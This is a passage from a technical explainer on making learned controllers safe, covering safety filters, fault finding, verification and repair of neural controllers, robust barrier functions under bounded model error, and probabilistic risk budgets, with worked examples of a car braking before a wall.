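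The simulating filter had no violations during training on either task, across five random seeds. The filter with the learned value had some, but fewer than either ordinary reinforcement learning or CPO, the cost-limiting algorithm from the first section. Both filtered policies earned at least as much reward as those baselines. On the circle task, the policy with the simulating filter also learned faster and earned clearly more, probably because it spent no time on runs that ended at the wall. These tests support the theorem only indirectly, since neither filter was perfect, but they show that filtering need not reduce reward. The simulating filter also had an exact model, which a real robot would not have.

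Adding a filter only after training is more likely to hurt performance. A network trained without the filter may repeatedly propose the same unsafe action. Jin and colleagues warn that the robot may then oscillate or get stuck at the edge of the safe set and never finish its task. In their method, when the network's policy would become unsafe within the next few steps, the program simulates the filter's corrections and temporarily adjusts its estimates of how good each action is. In their grid-world experiments, even a short look ahead was often enough to find the best path.

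### Can a policy come to rely on its filter?

Training a policy behind a filter creates a different problem, because the policy may not learn to avoid unsafe actions itself. Suppose the car is 26 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, and its filter replaces any unsafe action with full braking. Whether the network chooses to accelerate, hold its speed or brake fully, the car brakes fully and the reward is the same. Since the reward doesn't favour braking, the network may learn to accelerate towards the wall. This does no harm until the filter fails or someone removes it.

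The theorem by Oh and colleagues does not rule this out, because it covers only the policy together with the same filter. A designer could subtract a small amount of reward for each correction. With a perfect filter, this penalty does not lower the best achievable return, because a safe policy never triggers a correction. A policy that was optimal under the penalized reward would not need the filter on its own runs. But training only approximates such a policy, so removing the filter would still require separate evidence that the network is safe.

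### Finding the action that made a crash unavoidable

Testing can provide some of that evidence by finding mistakes. A run that ends in a crash does not by itself show which action was wrong, because the decisive mistake may have come many steps earlier. Jain and colleagues define a *fault* as an action that the policy takes in a safe state and that has an unsafe state as a possible outcome. A state is unsafe if it is fatal or lead-to-fatal.

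The network in the pruning example always ranks the highest speed first on the ten-cell grid. Without pruning, it holds the car's speed at $(4,3)$, and the car reaches $(1,3)$ and then hits the wall. A program working backwards from the crash finds that $(1,3)$ is unsafe and $(4,3)$ is safe, so the fault is holding the speed at $(4,3)$. Accelerating earlier was harmless because the car could still have braked.

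The method of Jain and colleagues first searches for runs that fail. Wherever an action has several possible outcomes, the program favors those closer to violating the safety condition. If it cannot determine which is closest, it can search further ahead. This approach found many more failures than choosing outcomes at random, though the deepest searches took by far the longest. The program then uses the forward-search algorithms described earlier to check the states along each failed run, starting from the end. It stores the result for each state and uses it to help check the next.

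The most effective algorithm found at least one fault in 86% of the failed runs, and almost always exactly one. The other runs may have started in unsafe states, or the check may not have finished. A run can have more than one fault because a lucky outcome can return the system to the safe set, where the policy may make another mistake.

Correcting a single fault may not be enough to make a run safe. Jain and colleagues also looked for safe policies that differ from the learned one only once or twice during a run, and for many states no such policy existed. In the car example, after the car brakes at $(4,3)$, the network would accelerate at $(2,2)$, at $(1,1)$ and even at $(1,0)$, where the car has stopped one cell from the wall. A safe policy would have to override the network's choice at every step from then on.

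Each fault that a search finds is a proven defect, but finding none does not show that the untried runs are safe. A formal check has the same weakness if its model consists only of recorded runs. In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) summarised recorded runs as a graph, checked it with a verification program, and then searched for failures that the graph had missed. They also added a filter that switched to another policy when a learned estimate of risk was high.

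With the filter, the verification program reported no violations in two navigation tasks, but the search still found 63 in one and 57 in the other, down from 94 and 86 without the filter. These figures are rough because the search counts a violation whenever the learned estimate exceeds a threshold, whether or not a collision follows. Even so, the graph clearly did not cover everything the system could do.

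### Verifying every run from a set of starting states

*Closed-loop verification* covers all runs from a given region by computing how whole sets of states move forward. "Closed-loop" means that the calculation includes both the controller and the machine it controls. Let $X_0$ be the set of starting states. At each step $k$, the program works out which actions the controller can take in $X_k$ and computes a set $X_{k+1}$ that contains every possible next state. It also checks the motion between decisions.

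If no fatal state appears in the first $T$ steps, the controller is safe for that long. If the program finds that

$$X_{k+1} \subseteq X_k$$

at some step and has found nothing fatal up to then, the controller is safe forever, because no later step can lead anywhere new. Unlike pruning, this calculation follows only the actions that one particular controller takes. It can therefore ignore most of the state space, but its result does not carry over to another controller or to starting states outside $X_0$.

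Networks make the calculation difficult because they can choose a different action at every point of a set, and the program has to bound all of these actions. Kresse and colleagues avoid this by using controllers that divide their inputs into finitely many *policy cells*, with one action for each cell. These controllers are trained by gradient descent, like ordinary networks, but work as exact digital circuits made of small lookup tables. The program represents sets as boxes, with a range for each variable, and splits a box wherever it crosses a cell boundary, so that every state in a box receives the same action.

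If a box touches a fatal state, the program cannot certify the controller. The controller may still be safe, because the boxes over-approximate the motion.

### How ReachECO repairs a controller

ReachECO, by Kresse and colleagues, uses a failed verification to work out which actions to change. It keeps a *losing set* of states it has so far proved to be fatal, or to lead to a fatal state under the actions the repair may use. At first, the set may contain only the fatal states. A box of states fails if its motion touches a fatal state or its next box touches the losing set.

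For each failed box, ReachECO looks for another action. If none works, it backtracks to the box one step earlier, where it now needs two safe steps in a row:

$$\exists a_0:\ \text{safe}(B_0,a_0)\ \text{ and }\ \forall B_1 \in \text{next}(B_0,a_0)\ \ \exists a_1:\ \text{safe}(B_1,a_1)$$

In words, the earlier box $B_0$ must have a safe action after which every possible next box $B_1$ also has a safe action. Each further step back adds another "for every" and another "there is" to the condition. This is again a game between the controller and the worst outcome, but ReachECO examines only the part of the game around a failure.

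The network that always chooses the highest speed shows how the repair proceeds. On the ten-cell grid, each box is a single state.

1. The forward check reaches $(1,3)$, where the network's action hits the wall. Braking hits it too, so $(1,3)$ joins the losing set.
2. ReachECO backtracks to $(4,3)$ and finds that braking there and again at $(2,2)$ is safe for two steps. It changes both actions.
3. The forward check resumes from $(4,3)$. At $(1,1)$ the network would hit the wall, so ReachECO changes the action to braking. At $(1,0)$ it changes the action to staying at rest.
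4. The car now stays at $(1,0)$, so the next set of states is the same as the last, and the check ends with a proof for all time.

The repair changes the network's output in four of the 40 states. A car that starts at $(5,3)$ would still crash, because $X_0$ contained only the start at rest ten cells from the wall.

In larger problems, separate repairs may require different actions in the same cell. ReachECO therefore stores all the safe continuations it finds for each failure and gives them to a constraint solver, which searches for one action per cell that satisfies every requirement and stays close to the original controller. If no such combination exists, ReachECO backtracks further. The final corrections form a small table, and the circuit adds the matching one to the controller's output whenever the state lies in a repaired cell.

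Kresse and colleagues prove three properties of the method:

- *Soundness*: if ReachECO returns a controller, no run from the starting set enters a fatal state within the certified time. The proof requires the boxes to contain everything the real system can do.
- *Termination*: the method always stops if the cells, the actions and the horizon are finite and the solver finds a solution whenever there is one. Each new requirement rules out the controller that has just failed, and only finitely many controllers are possible.
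- *Relative completeness*: if the search tries every action and some controller with the same cells would pass the box-based check, ReachECO finds one that passes.

Trying every action is often impractical, so a weaker version of the last result requires only that the search try that passing controller's actions. If ReachECO returns "unknown", a safe controller may still exist, because the boxes may have been too coarse or the search too narrow.

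### What the experiments found

| Task | Failures in test runs before repair | Changes | Time to verify and repair | Certified safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control, five controllers | 12% to 33% | 13% of states on average | 19 s on average | forever |
| Docking2D, three controllers | 0%, 0% and 24% | 5, 0 and 3,309 cells | 15, 23 and 65 min | until docked |
| Car2D, one controller | none in 1,000 runs | 39 cells | 42 s | for 100 steps or until the goal |

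The cruise-control figures are for repairs that began with only the fatal states and considered only full braking as an alternative. When ReachECO was given the exact losing set at the start, it took 2 seconds and changed 8% of states. On a smaller version of the task with eleven alternative actions, the repair took 163 seconds without a growing losing set, 29 seconds with one, and 3 seconds with the exact set. Computing a safe set first is therefore still worthwhile where possible.

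The cruise-control task is easier than real driving. The car in front never changes speed, and the relative acceleration can reach 100 m/s², more than twelve times the braking assumed for the car and the wall.

Retraining changed the controllers much more. Kresse and colleagues trained the same kind of controller on corrected examples until it passed verification, which changed its output in 97% of states. Another method trained an ordinary network for another 200,000 steps with a safety-based reward, but none of its versions passed every test run.

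In Docking2D, a spacecraft approaches a docking point and must stay below a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. No entrant in a 2025 verification competition had certified the whole starting region, and Kresse and colleagues certified a larger one. Some runs needed more than 850 steps. They changed 3,309 cells in the worst controller, less than 0.001% of its total.

Car2D, in which a car steers between obstacles, shows the difference between testing and verification most clearly. The original controller passed all 1,000 test runs, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. Some of the cells that ReachECO then changed lie where the test runs almost never went. Those cells may have contained rare crashes, or the boxes may have been larger than the car's real motion. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell which, but the proof succeeds after the change.

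All these systems have only two to four state variables. Kresse and colleagues name higher dimensions as the main challenge for future work, along with long backward searches, which quickly become computationally demanding.

### Choosing between a filter and a repair

The methods differ in how much work remains while the machine is running. The table assumes a sound model and accurate sensors.

| Method | Needed at run time | Left unproved |
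|---|---|---|
| Filter with a stored safe set | a check of each action and a safe substitute | that the machine completes its task |
| Model predictive shielding | a simulation of up to $N + 1$ steps for each decision | that the machine completes its task |
| Fault testing | nothing | the safety of every run not tried |
| Verification and repair | the controller and its table of corrections | safety from other starting states or after the certified time |

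A filter's guarantee does not depend on the network, so a filter suits networks that will keep changing or are far too large to verify. But it has to run correctly and on time at every step, and a filter that relies on a learned safety value needs its own proof.

A repaired controller needs no simulation and no separate backup policy at run time. In the cruise-control task, the corrections added only 100 to 250 lookup tables, so they suit small, fast hardware. However, any retraining invalidates the proof, so the designer has to verify the controller again.

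Designers can also combine verification with a filter. Kresse and colleagues cite work by Corsi and others that uses verification in advance to find the regions where a network might be unsafe, so the filter only has to be active there.

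## What happens when the model is wrong by a bounded amount?

The guarantees for pruned graphs, filters and repairs all depend on a model, and no model of a real machine is exact. Brakes fade, loads shift and the wind differs from one street to the next. But engineers can often bound the error, for example by establishing that a car's brakes deliver between 6 and 8 m/s² of deceleration. A guarantee can still hold if the calculation allows for every error within the bounds. Doing so makes the safe set smaller, and sometimes too small to be useful.

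### Transition sets and sound models

To allow for error, the model predicts a set of possible next states instead of a single one. Earlier, this *transition set* $T(s,a)$ listed outcomes that could vary from step to step, such as brakes working or failing. It can also account for a quantity that is fixed but unknown. If the brakes slow the car at a fixed rate known only to be between 6 and 8 m/s², $T(s,a)$ contains the next state for every rate in that range. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, use such sets to cover uncertainty about the machine, disturbances to its inputs and errors in measuring its state.

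Let $R(s,a)$ be the states that can really follow action $a$ in state $s$. The model is sound if

$$R(s,a) \subseteq T(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

If the model works with cells, the same condition applies to the cells that contain the real states. This relation is called *feedback refinement*. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) also requires that the real machine be able to carry out every action the model allows.

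Suppose a program prunes the graph against every outcome in $T$ and arrives at the safe set $S_T$. In a state of $S_T$, every surviving action satisfies $R(s,a) \subseteq T(s,a) \subseteq S_T$. By the earlier induction, the real machine never leaves $S_T$ if it starts there and takes only surviving actions. The model doesn't have to be accurate, because $T(s,a)$ may contain many states that the machine never enters, as long as it also contains every state in $R(s,a)$.

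Extra states do cost something, though. Take two models with $T_1(s,a) \subseteq T_2(s,a)$ everywhere. From each state in $S_{T_2}$, some action keeps every outcome in $T_2$ inside $S_{T_2}$. That action also keeps every outcome in $T_1$ inside, because there are no others. So $S_{T_2}$ is control-invariant under the smaller model too, and since $S_{T_1}$ is the largest such set without fatal states,

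$$S_{T_2} \subseteq S_{T_1}.$$

Likewise, any action permitted under the larger model is also permitted under the smaller one. Widening the transition sets can therefore remove safe states and permitted actions but never add any.

### A car that slips

On the ten-cell grid, a car moved forward by exactly as many cells as the speed it chose. Suppose the road is slippery, so that a car that chooses a nonzero speed may slide one cell further. A car seven cells from the wall that chooses speed 2 now ends up five or four cells from it.

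With slip, the car needs 1, 3 and 6 cells to stop safely from speeds 1, 2 and 3, compared with 1, 2 and 4 without slip. At speed 1 it brakes to a standstill and can't slide. At speed 2 it brakes to speed 1, covers up to two cells and must still have one left. At speed 3 it brakes to speed 2, covers up to three cells and must still have three left. Slip adds $(2,2)$, $(4,3)$ and $(5,3)$ to the lead-to-fatal states, raising the total from four to seven, and pruning now removes 39 of the 100 actions, up from 24.

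| New speed | Permitted from, without slip | Permitted from, with slip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 cell | 1 cell |
| 1 | 2 cells | 3 cells |
| 2 | 4 cells | 6 cells |
| 3 | 7 cells | 10 cells |

The last row means that a fairly small error prevents a car starting at rest ten cells away from ever reaching the top speed of 3 on this road, since the car would have to choose that speed before moving.

Ignoring the error is worse. A filter that uses the graph without slip certifies $(4,3)$ as safe, because braking leads to $(2,2)$. The car brakes, slides, and ends up at $(1,2)$. It has followed its certified policy exactly and has not touched the wall, so an alarm triggered only by fatal states does not go off. But the slide has made a crash unavoidable, because every action at $(1,2)$ hits the wall on the next step.

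Larger transition sets shrink the safe set further. In the extreme case described earlier, where the brakes may fail at every step, only the stationary states are safe.

### Brakes that are weaker than the model assumes

The same thing happens with continuous distances. If the model uses a braking deceleration of 8 m/s² but the car actually brakes at 6 m/s², the car needs $20^2/12 = 33.3$ metres to stop from 20 m/s, while the model predicts 25. If the car starts to brake 30 metres from the wall, the nominal barrier function $h = d - v^2/16$ gives a reserve of 5 metres, but the car hits the wall at $\sqrt{400 - 2 \cdot 6 \cdot 30} \approx 6.3$ m/s.

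The repair is to build the barrier function from the weakest braking that the bound allows. Let the command $u$ run from 0 (no braking) to 1 (full braking), and let the car slow down at $ub$, where $b$ is unknown but at least 6. Define

$$h(d,v) = d - \frac{v^2}{12}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \dot h = -v + \frac{v\,u\,b}{6} \;\ge\; -v + vu .$$

The last step uses only $b \ge 6$. The barrier condition $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$ therefore holds for every possible $b$ if

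$$u \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha h}{v}.$$

The condition no longer depends on the unknown $b$. While $h \ge 0$, the right-hand side is at most 1, so full braking always satisfies the condition, even if the brakes vary between 6 and 8 m/s² during the stop. However, the car must start braking farther from the wall. With $\alpha = 1$, a car at 20 m/s and 45 metres from the wall could hold its speed if its brakes were known to deliver 8 m/s². With the uncertain brakes, it must apply at least 42% of its braking force.

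Most machines have no formula this convenient. A more general approach estimates $\dot h$ from the model, works out that the estimate is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, and demands

$$\dot h_{\text{model}} \ge -\alpha h + \varepsilon .$$

*Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) adds a similar margin for a machine whose dynamics are unknown. The filter enforces safety on a reference model that the machine is supposed to follow, and the margin accounts for the machine's deviation from that model.

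### When no command satisfies the barrier condition

A margin of this kind can ask for more than the machine can do. Suppose the designer keeps the old function $h = d - v^2/16$ but insists that the condition hold even for brakes of 6 m/s². This gives

$$\tfrac{6}{8}\,u \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha h}{v}.$$

Since $u$ cannot exceed 1, no command satisfies the condition once $h$ falls below $v/(4\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 1$ and a speed of 20 m/s, $h$ reaches this threshold 30 metres from the wall. Below the threshold the condition is *infeasible*, so the filter has no acceptable action to substitute, and the proof does not cover what it does next. At exactly 30 metres full braking still satisfies the condition, but a moment later no command does, so the condition is not recursively feasible.

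A better choice of $h$ solved the problem for the car, but this does not work when the bound is too wide. If $b$ may be anything from 0 to 8, the stopping distance has no upper limit, so no barrier function can certify a moving car.

Infeasibility can also come from the geometry. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, tested a barrier filter on a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. The filter found no acceptable command in 13% of time steps, when the car was heading straight for the centre of an obstacle and a small turn either way would make no immediate difference to the distance between them.

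In *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023) have the controller gather data when the condition is infeasible. They show that if the controller samples fast enough, the measurements shrink the error term enough to make the condition feasible again before the machine leaves the safe set. Their method needs no backup policy, but it assumes a valid barrier function, a limit on how fast the state can change, and a command that would satisfy the true condition with a margin. The car with uncertain brakes meets the last requirement only if its real brakes are stronger than the barrier function assumes.

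### Why predictions widen

Small model errors accumulate over a long prediction. If a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes fully and decelerates at somewhere between 6 and 8 m/s², its predicted position is uncertain by 1 metre after one second and by 4 metres after two. A planner that requires every predicted position to avoid a wall will reject more plans the further ahead it predicts.

Some of this width arises only because the prediction assumes a fixed list of actions. Suppose gusts push a drone in a corridor up to one cell left or right at every step. Under a fixed plan, its possible positions after five steps cover 11 cells, and the planner may conclude that the corridor is too narrow. But a drone that sees its position and can move one cell back after each gust stays within a band three cells wide. Pruning accounts for this because the backup on the graph chooses each action after the previous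 outcome has occurred. A planner can do the same by predicting under a feedback policy, but it then has to find a policy instead of a sequence of actions.

### The dilemma of the bound

The engineer still has to choose how large an error to allow for. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) gives the classic account of why this is hard. A wide bound produces a small safe set and leaves a learning controller little room to explore, but if the bound is so narrow that the real error exceeds it, the guarantee no longer applies to the real machine.

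They write the dynamics as

$$\dot x = f(x, u, d(x)),$$

where $f$ is known and the *disturbance* $d(x)$ stands for everything the model gets wrong in state $x$. The designer doesn't know $d(x)$ but supplies a set $\hat D(x)$ that should contain it. Safety then becomes a *differential game*, the continuous version of the game on a graph, in which the opponent may choose any disturbance in $\hat D(x)$. The opponent may react to the controller's present action but cannot foresee later ones. The solution is a Hamilton-Jacobi value $V(x)$, and the safe set consists of the states with $V(x) \ge 0$. The filter overrides the learned policy only at the boundary, with the action that raises $V$ fastest against the worst disturbance.

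The theory so far requires the bound to be right everywhere, but Fisac and colleagues proved that a weaker condition is enough. For any number $\alpha \ge 0$, the controller can keep the machine inside the set where $V(x) \ge \alpha$ if the bound is correct along the set's edge, where $V(x) = \alpha$. The machine would have to cross that edge to leave, so it stays inside however wrong the model is elsewhere.

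Take the car with $V = d - v^2/12$, and suppose the last 5 metres before the wall are covered in unsuspected ice, where the braking bound of 6 m/s² is false. Every state with $V = 5$ is at least 5 metres from the wall, on good road, so a car that begins to brake at $V = 5$ stops before it reaches the ice. A filter that intervenes only at $V = 0$ would let the car slide onto the ice at 7.7 m/s. The theorem guarantees safety for a controller that intervenes early enough, but it does not specify how early that is.

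### Checking the bound in flight

Fisac and colleagues therefore have the machine check its model. At each moment it compares its measured acceleration with the predicted one, and the difference measures $d(x)$. From these measurements, a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function along with its uncertainty, gives the probability that the true disturbance lies within $\hat D(x)$. If the probability falls below a threshold, the filter takes over even if $V$ is still positive.

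Ideally, the machine would compute the probability that the bound holds along at least one complete edge between itself and danger. That calculation involves infinitely many states, and numerical methods could handle only about 25 sample points at once. The experiments instead checked the bound only at the current state. This gives a weaker, local assurance that, with at least the threshold probability, the safety action does not lower $V$ at that moment.

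The check gives advance warning only if the error changes gradually. For example, if the measured disturbance is 0.5 m/s² inside the bound and the gap can shrink by at most 2 m/s² per second, the bound will remain valid for at least another quarter of a second.

Three experiments tested different parts of the scheme on small quadrotors, which learned to follow a changing altitude between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres.

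In the first flight, the learning controller started in mid-air with all its parameters at zero, so the quadrotor began to fall. The filter, which assumed an error of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction, applied full thrust and stopped the fall just above the floor. For a while the filter intervened so often that it slowed the learning, because the controller could not observe the effect of its own commands. After about 60 seconds the quadrotor roughly followed its target, and it never crashed.

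The second flight began with the same wide bound, then switched to one estimated from 10 seconds of data. This bound was too narrow, so the safe set calculated from it was too large. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the bound, and the online check compensated for the learning error by having the filter repeatedly steer the vehicle away from the floor. A third estimate, from 20 seconds of data, gave a safe set between the first two in size, and the vehicle went back to following its target.

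For the third flight, the team switched on a fan that the model did not include, aimed so that its effect was stronger near the ground. Without the online check, the quadrotor hit the floor several times, even though its filter allowed for errors of 2 m/s². With the check, it detected the discrepancy and stayed out of the airflow. The theory assumes that the disturbance depends only on the state, and turning on a fan violates that assumption. The theorem therefore does not guarantee this result, although the result is encouraging evidence for the method.

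All three flights used a model with two variables, height and vertical speed, and an external camera system that measured the state. Recomputing the safe set took about 2 seconds. Shih, Meier and Rai point out in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* that this recomputation becomes intractable for larger systems. They instead train a safety policy in advance for many possible values of quantities such as mass, then simulate it from the current state using the latest estimates. This works in simulation for a quadrotor with eight state variables, but a trained policy and a limited set of simulations do not prove that the system is safe.

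### Bounds that change along the way

Later work has tried to ease the dilemma by letting the bound depend on the machine's position. A drone flying between buildings can measure the wind around it but not the wind round the next corner. In *From Space to Time*, Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025) assume that wind changes by a limited amount per metre. Since the drone's speed is also limited, the wind acting on it can change only by a limited amount per second. Their filter starts from the measured wind and lets the bound grow steadily over the prediction until it reaches the strongest wind possible.

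The drone also needs a region where it can stay safe in any wind, such as the open air above the roofs, and it must be able to get there before the assumed wind reaches its maximum. If the wind now pushes with 1 unit of force and is rising by 0.5 units per second towards a possible maximum of 5, the drone has 8 seconds to reach that region.

Tonkens and colleagues compared three assumptions over 50 simulated flights through a windy city, with safe sets calculated on a grid:

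| Assumed wind | Flights that violated safety | Average closest distance to each goal |
|---|---|---|
| stays as measured | 96% | 1.09 |
| strongest possible everywhere | 0% | 1.95 |
| grows from the measured value | 2% | 0.78 |

The worst-case filter was safe largely because the drone often never left its starting region. With the growing bound, the drone was nearly as safe and got closest to its goals. The remaining failures occurred because the filter estimates the rate of growth from recent measurements. Using the largest possible rate would restore the guarantee, but it would also bring back much of the caution. When a neural network replaced the grid, violations rose to 34%. Many occurred in places with little wind, which suggests errors in the network.

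In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) tested how a safety filter for a car at the limit of its grip performs with the wrong friction coefficient. The filter uses a single network that covers a range of coefficients and takes the estimated value as an input. In simulation, the car stayed on the track in all 30 trials at every friction level when the estimate was correct, and still did so when it was off by about 0.10. At a true value of 0.92, overestimating by 0.20 led to violations in 43% of trials, and errors of 0.30 led to violations in roughly 90%.

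*Under*estimating grip by 0.20 was almost as bad, at 40%. The rule that a more cautious model only shrinks the safe set does not apply here, because it holds only when one model's transition set contains the other's. A model with friction 0.72 predicts different behaviour from that of a car with friction 0.92, rather than a wider range that includes it. Underestimating the brakes is harmless in front of a wall, because the car stops sooner than predicted. In a bend, however, a steering command meant for a slippery road can take a car with better grip off the track. Overestimating grip was clearly worse on slippery surfaces. At a true value of 0.72, it led to violations in 73% of trials, compared with 17% for an equal underestimate.

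A version of the filter that used the worst value across friction levels within 10% of the assumed one had no violations in its tests. It was slightly slower on new tracks, averaging 12.66 m/s instead of 13.07. Taking the worst value is still weaker than solving a game against unknown friction, because the car may be recoverable at each friction level by a different steering command, with no single command that works for all of them.

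Sahin and colleagues also put the filter on a full-size car and told a professional driver to try to drive it off the track. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time, and the car's centre stayed within the track boundaries in every session. The filter's assumed friction ranged from 0.80 to 1.00, while the surface's actual friction was estimated at 0.92. These errors were within the range that had been safe in simulation, so the runs don't show what a real car does when the error is larger.

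### Sensing, timing and labels

Even with a perfect model of the brakes, the car can hit the wall if the speedometer is wrong, the command arrives late or the wall is closer than the map shows. Each of these errors can have its own bound, and each requires a different change to the calculation. The table gives the shortest distance from the wall at which the car may still travel at 20 m/s by its own speedometer.

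| Error | Example of a bound | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 25 m |
| dynamics | brakes deliver 6 to 8 m/s² | 33.3 m |
| sensing | speed wrong by up to 1 m/s, distance by up to 0.5 m | 28.1 m |
| timing | brakes respond up to 0.2 s late | 29 m |
| fatal-state labels | wall up to 1 m closer than marked | 26 m |
| all four | | 42.5 m |

The combined allowance is about a metre larger than the sum of the separate ones, because an unnoticed extra 1 m/s adds more stopping distance when the brakes are also weak and late.

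With a sensing error, a measurement narrows the system's state only to a set of possibilities, and an action is guaranteed safe only if it is safe from every state in that set. Full braking always meets this condition for the car, but in general there may be no such action. For example, if an obstacle could be slightly to the left or slightly to the right, there is a safe direction to swerve in either case, but the measurement doesn't determine which direction that is.

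Paudel and Borquez give two reasons why a filter fails if it treats the estimated state as the true one. The true state may already be unsafe when the filter first reacts, and the size of the error changes as new measurements arrive. In a simulated chase with deliberately noisy sensors, such a filter reduced the collision rate only from 25–31% to 24–30%. Their own filter, which includes the estimate's uncertainty in the state and lets an opponent choose the measurement errors within a bound, cut the rate to 0.1–2.5%. But its unsafe region was on average 14 to 37 times as large as the ordinary one, and it intervened in at least 91% of runs. It also guarantees only a probability of safety at each instant, not over a whole run.

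In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025), a robot whose barrier filter ignored measurement error drove off its platform and tipped over after 24 seconds. A robust filter that did not adapt its margin online also violated its safety constraint when the measurement error varied over time.

Timing errors also arise when a controller acts only at intervals, as in the earlier barrier-function example. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, simulated a small car among obstacles with perfect sensing and an exact model, and varied the interval from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. With a standard filter, only 5 to 11 runs in 100 were safe, because the car kept entering the unsafe region between decisions. Enlarging that region to include every state from which the car could enter it within one interval raised the number of safe runs to between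 67 and 86.

That is a large improvement, but still far from a guarantee. The enlarged region makes the filter react in time, but the safety action it then applies comes from the continuous calculation, which assumes that the controller can correct the action at any moment. In practice, the car holds each action for the whole interval. A graph whose edges cover the whole interval, as in the tilings described earlier, avoids this problem because it does not assume faster control than the machine has.

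No transition set can correct errors in the labels. The model may predict the car's position perfectly and still label it safe when it is not. In the tests by Sahin and colleagues, for instance, the safety condition applied to the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel could cross the boundary without counting as a violation. A designer who knows the car's width can fix this by moving the boundary inwards. The same method works for a wall whose position is uncertain by a metre, but not for the unmarked lorry from earlier, because an obstacle that is missing from the map cannot be enlarged.

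## What can be promised when model error is known only statistically?

The worst-case calculations in the previous section need a limit that the model error never exceeds. Often an engineer has only measurements, such as that the car slid in 10 of 1,000 trials, or that the predicted speed was usually within 0.2 m/s of the real one. Such data can support a probabilistic guarantee, but the meaning of the probability depends on where the uncertainty comes from.

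Suppose the brakes in a fleet of cars fail in 1% of emergency stops. If each stop carries an independent 1% risk, a car that makes 100 emergency stops will probably have at least one failure. If instead 1% of the cars left the factory with brakes that never work and the rest are sound, a car's chance of a failure is 1%, however many stops it makes. The first risk comes from *chance* in a system the engineer understands, and the second from *ignorance* about which system the engineer has. A single test stop shows whether a car has the factory defect, but no amount of testing removes the independent risk at each stop.

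### A limit on the total chance of a crash

Suppose the designer knows the probabilities exactly. On the ten-cell grid, let the car slide one extra cell with probability 0.01 whenever it chooses a nonzero speed. At $(4,3)$ it can avoid a crash only by braking fully. Even then, it stops in time only if it doesn't slide on the way to $(2,2)$ or on the next step, so it crashes with probability $1 - 0.99^2$, or 1.99%.

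Pruning against the worst outcome treated all seven lead-to-fatal states on the slippery road alike, although their risks differ widely. A crash is certain in four of them. In the other three, the risk under the best driving is 1.99% at $(4,3)$, 1% at $(2,2)$ and 0.01% at $(5,3)$, where the car crashes only if it slides twice in a row.

A program can calculate these risks with the backup used for pruning if it takes the average over outcomes instead of the maximum. Let $\rho(s)$ be the smallest probability of a crash that any policy can achieve from $s$, and $P(s,a,s')$ the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The program sets $\rho = 1$ at the fatal states and 0 elsewhere, and repeats

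$$\rho(s) \leftarrow \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\rho(s').$$

If the iteration stops too soon, the computed risk is too low. After one round, $(4,3)$ still has a computed risk of zero, because the risk from $(2,2)$ has not yet spread to it. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a version that also works down from an upper bound, and they build their filter on that bound.

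Their filter gives the policy a risk budget $q$, which starts at the total crash probability $p$ that the designer accepts. Whenever the policy chooses an action, it also decides how much budget $q'(s')$ to take into each possible next state, subject to two conditions:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,q'(s') \le q, \qquad q'(s') \ge \rho(s') \text{ for every } s'.$$

The expected budget therefore never grows. Entering a fatal state requires a budget of 1, because $\rho = 1$ there. So the car enters a fatal state with probability at most $p$, since a higher probability would raise its expected budget above $p$.

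In the previous section, worst-case pruning prevented a car that starts at rest ten cells from the wall from reaching speed 3 on the slippery road. With a limit of 3%, the car can reach that speed. It accelerates to speed 1 and then to 2, and with probability 0.9801 it doesn't slide either time and arrives at $(7,2)$. It needs no budget in the states it would have reached by sliding, so its budget at $(7,2)$ can be $0.03/0.9801$, or 3.06%. Choosing speed 3 there requires a budget of 2.97%, so the filter allows it.

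With a limit of 2%, the policy can still accelerate at $(7,2)$ with a probability of about 69% and hold its speed otherwise. The total risk is then exactly 2%, but a passenger in a car that accelerates still faces a risk of almost 3%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy trained behind this filter respects the limit, both during and after training. They also prove that if the program calculates $\rho$ exactly, the filter allows the best policy that respects the limit. They tested the method on six small simulated tasks, the largest with about 100,000 states, using limits between 0.1% and 5%. The filtered policies stayed within the limit throughout and earned more reward than two standard constrained reinforcement learning algorithms. The filter made learning much slower on two tasks where the shortest route ran dangerously close to lava.

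Failures can still occur when their probability stays within the limit. In the lava tasks, the limit was 1% per run, and training lasted 200,000 steps, with at most 600 steps per run. Training therefore included at least 333 runs, so the guarantee would have allowed an average of three or more deaths in the lava.

### How small risks add up

Many methods limit the risk of each step instead of a whole run. If every step has an independent failure chance of 0.001, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is

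$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

Even when failures are not independent, the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the chances of failure at each step. A designer can keep the total chance to at most 1% over 1,000 steps by allowing a 0.001% chance at each step. For a machine that runs indefinitely, the chance allowed at each step must shrink over time so that the sum stays finite.

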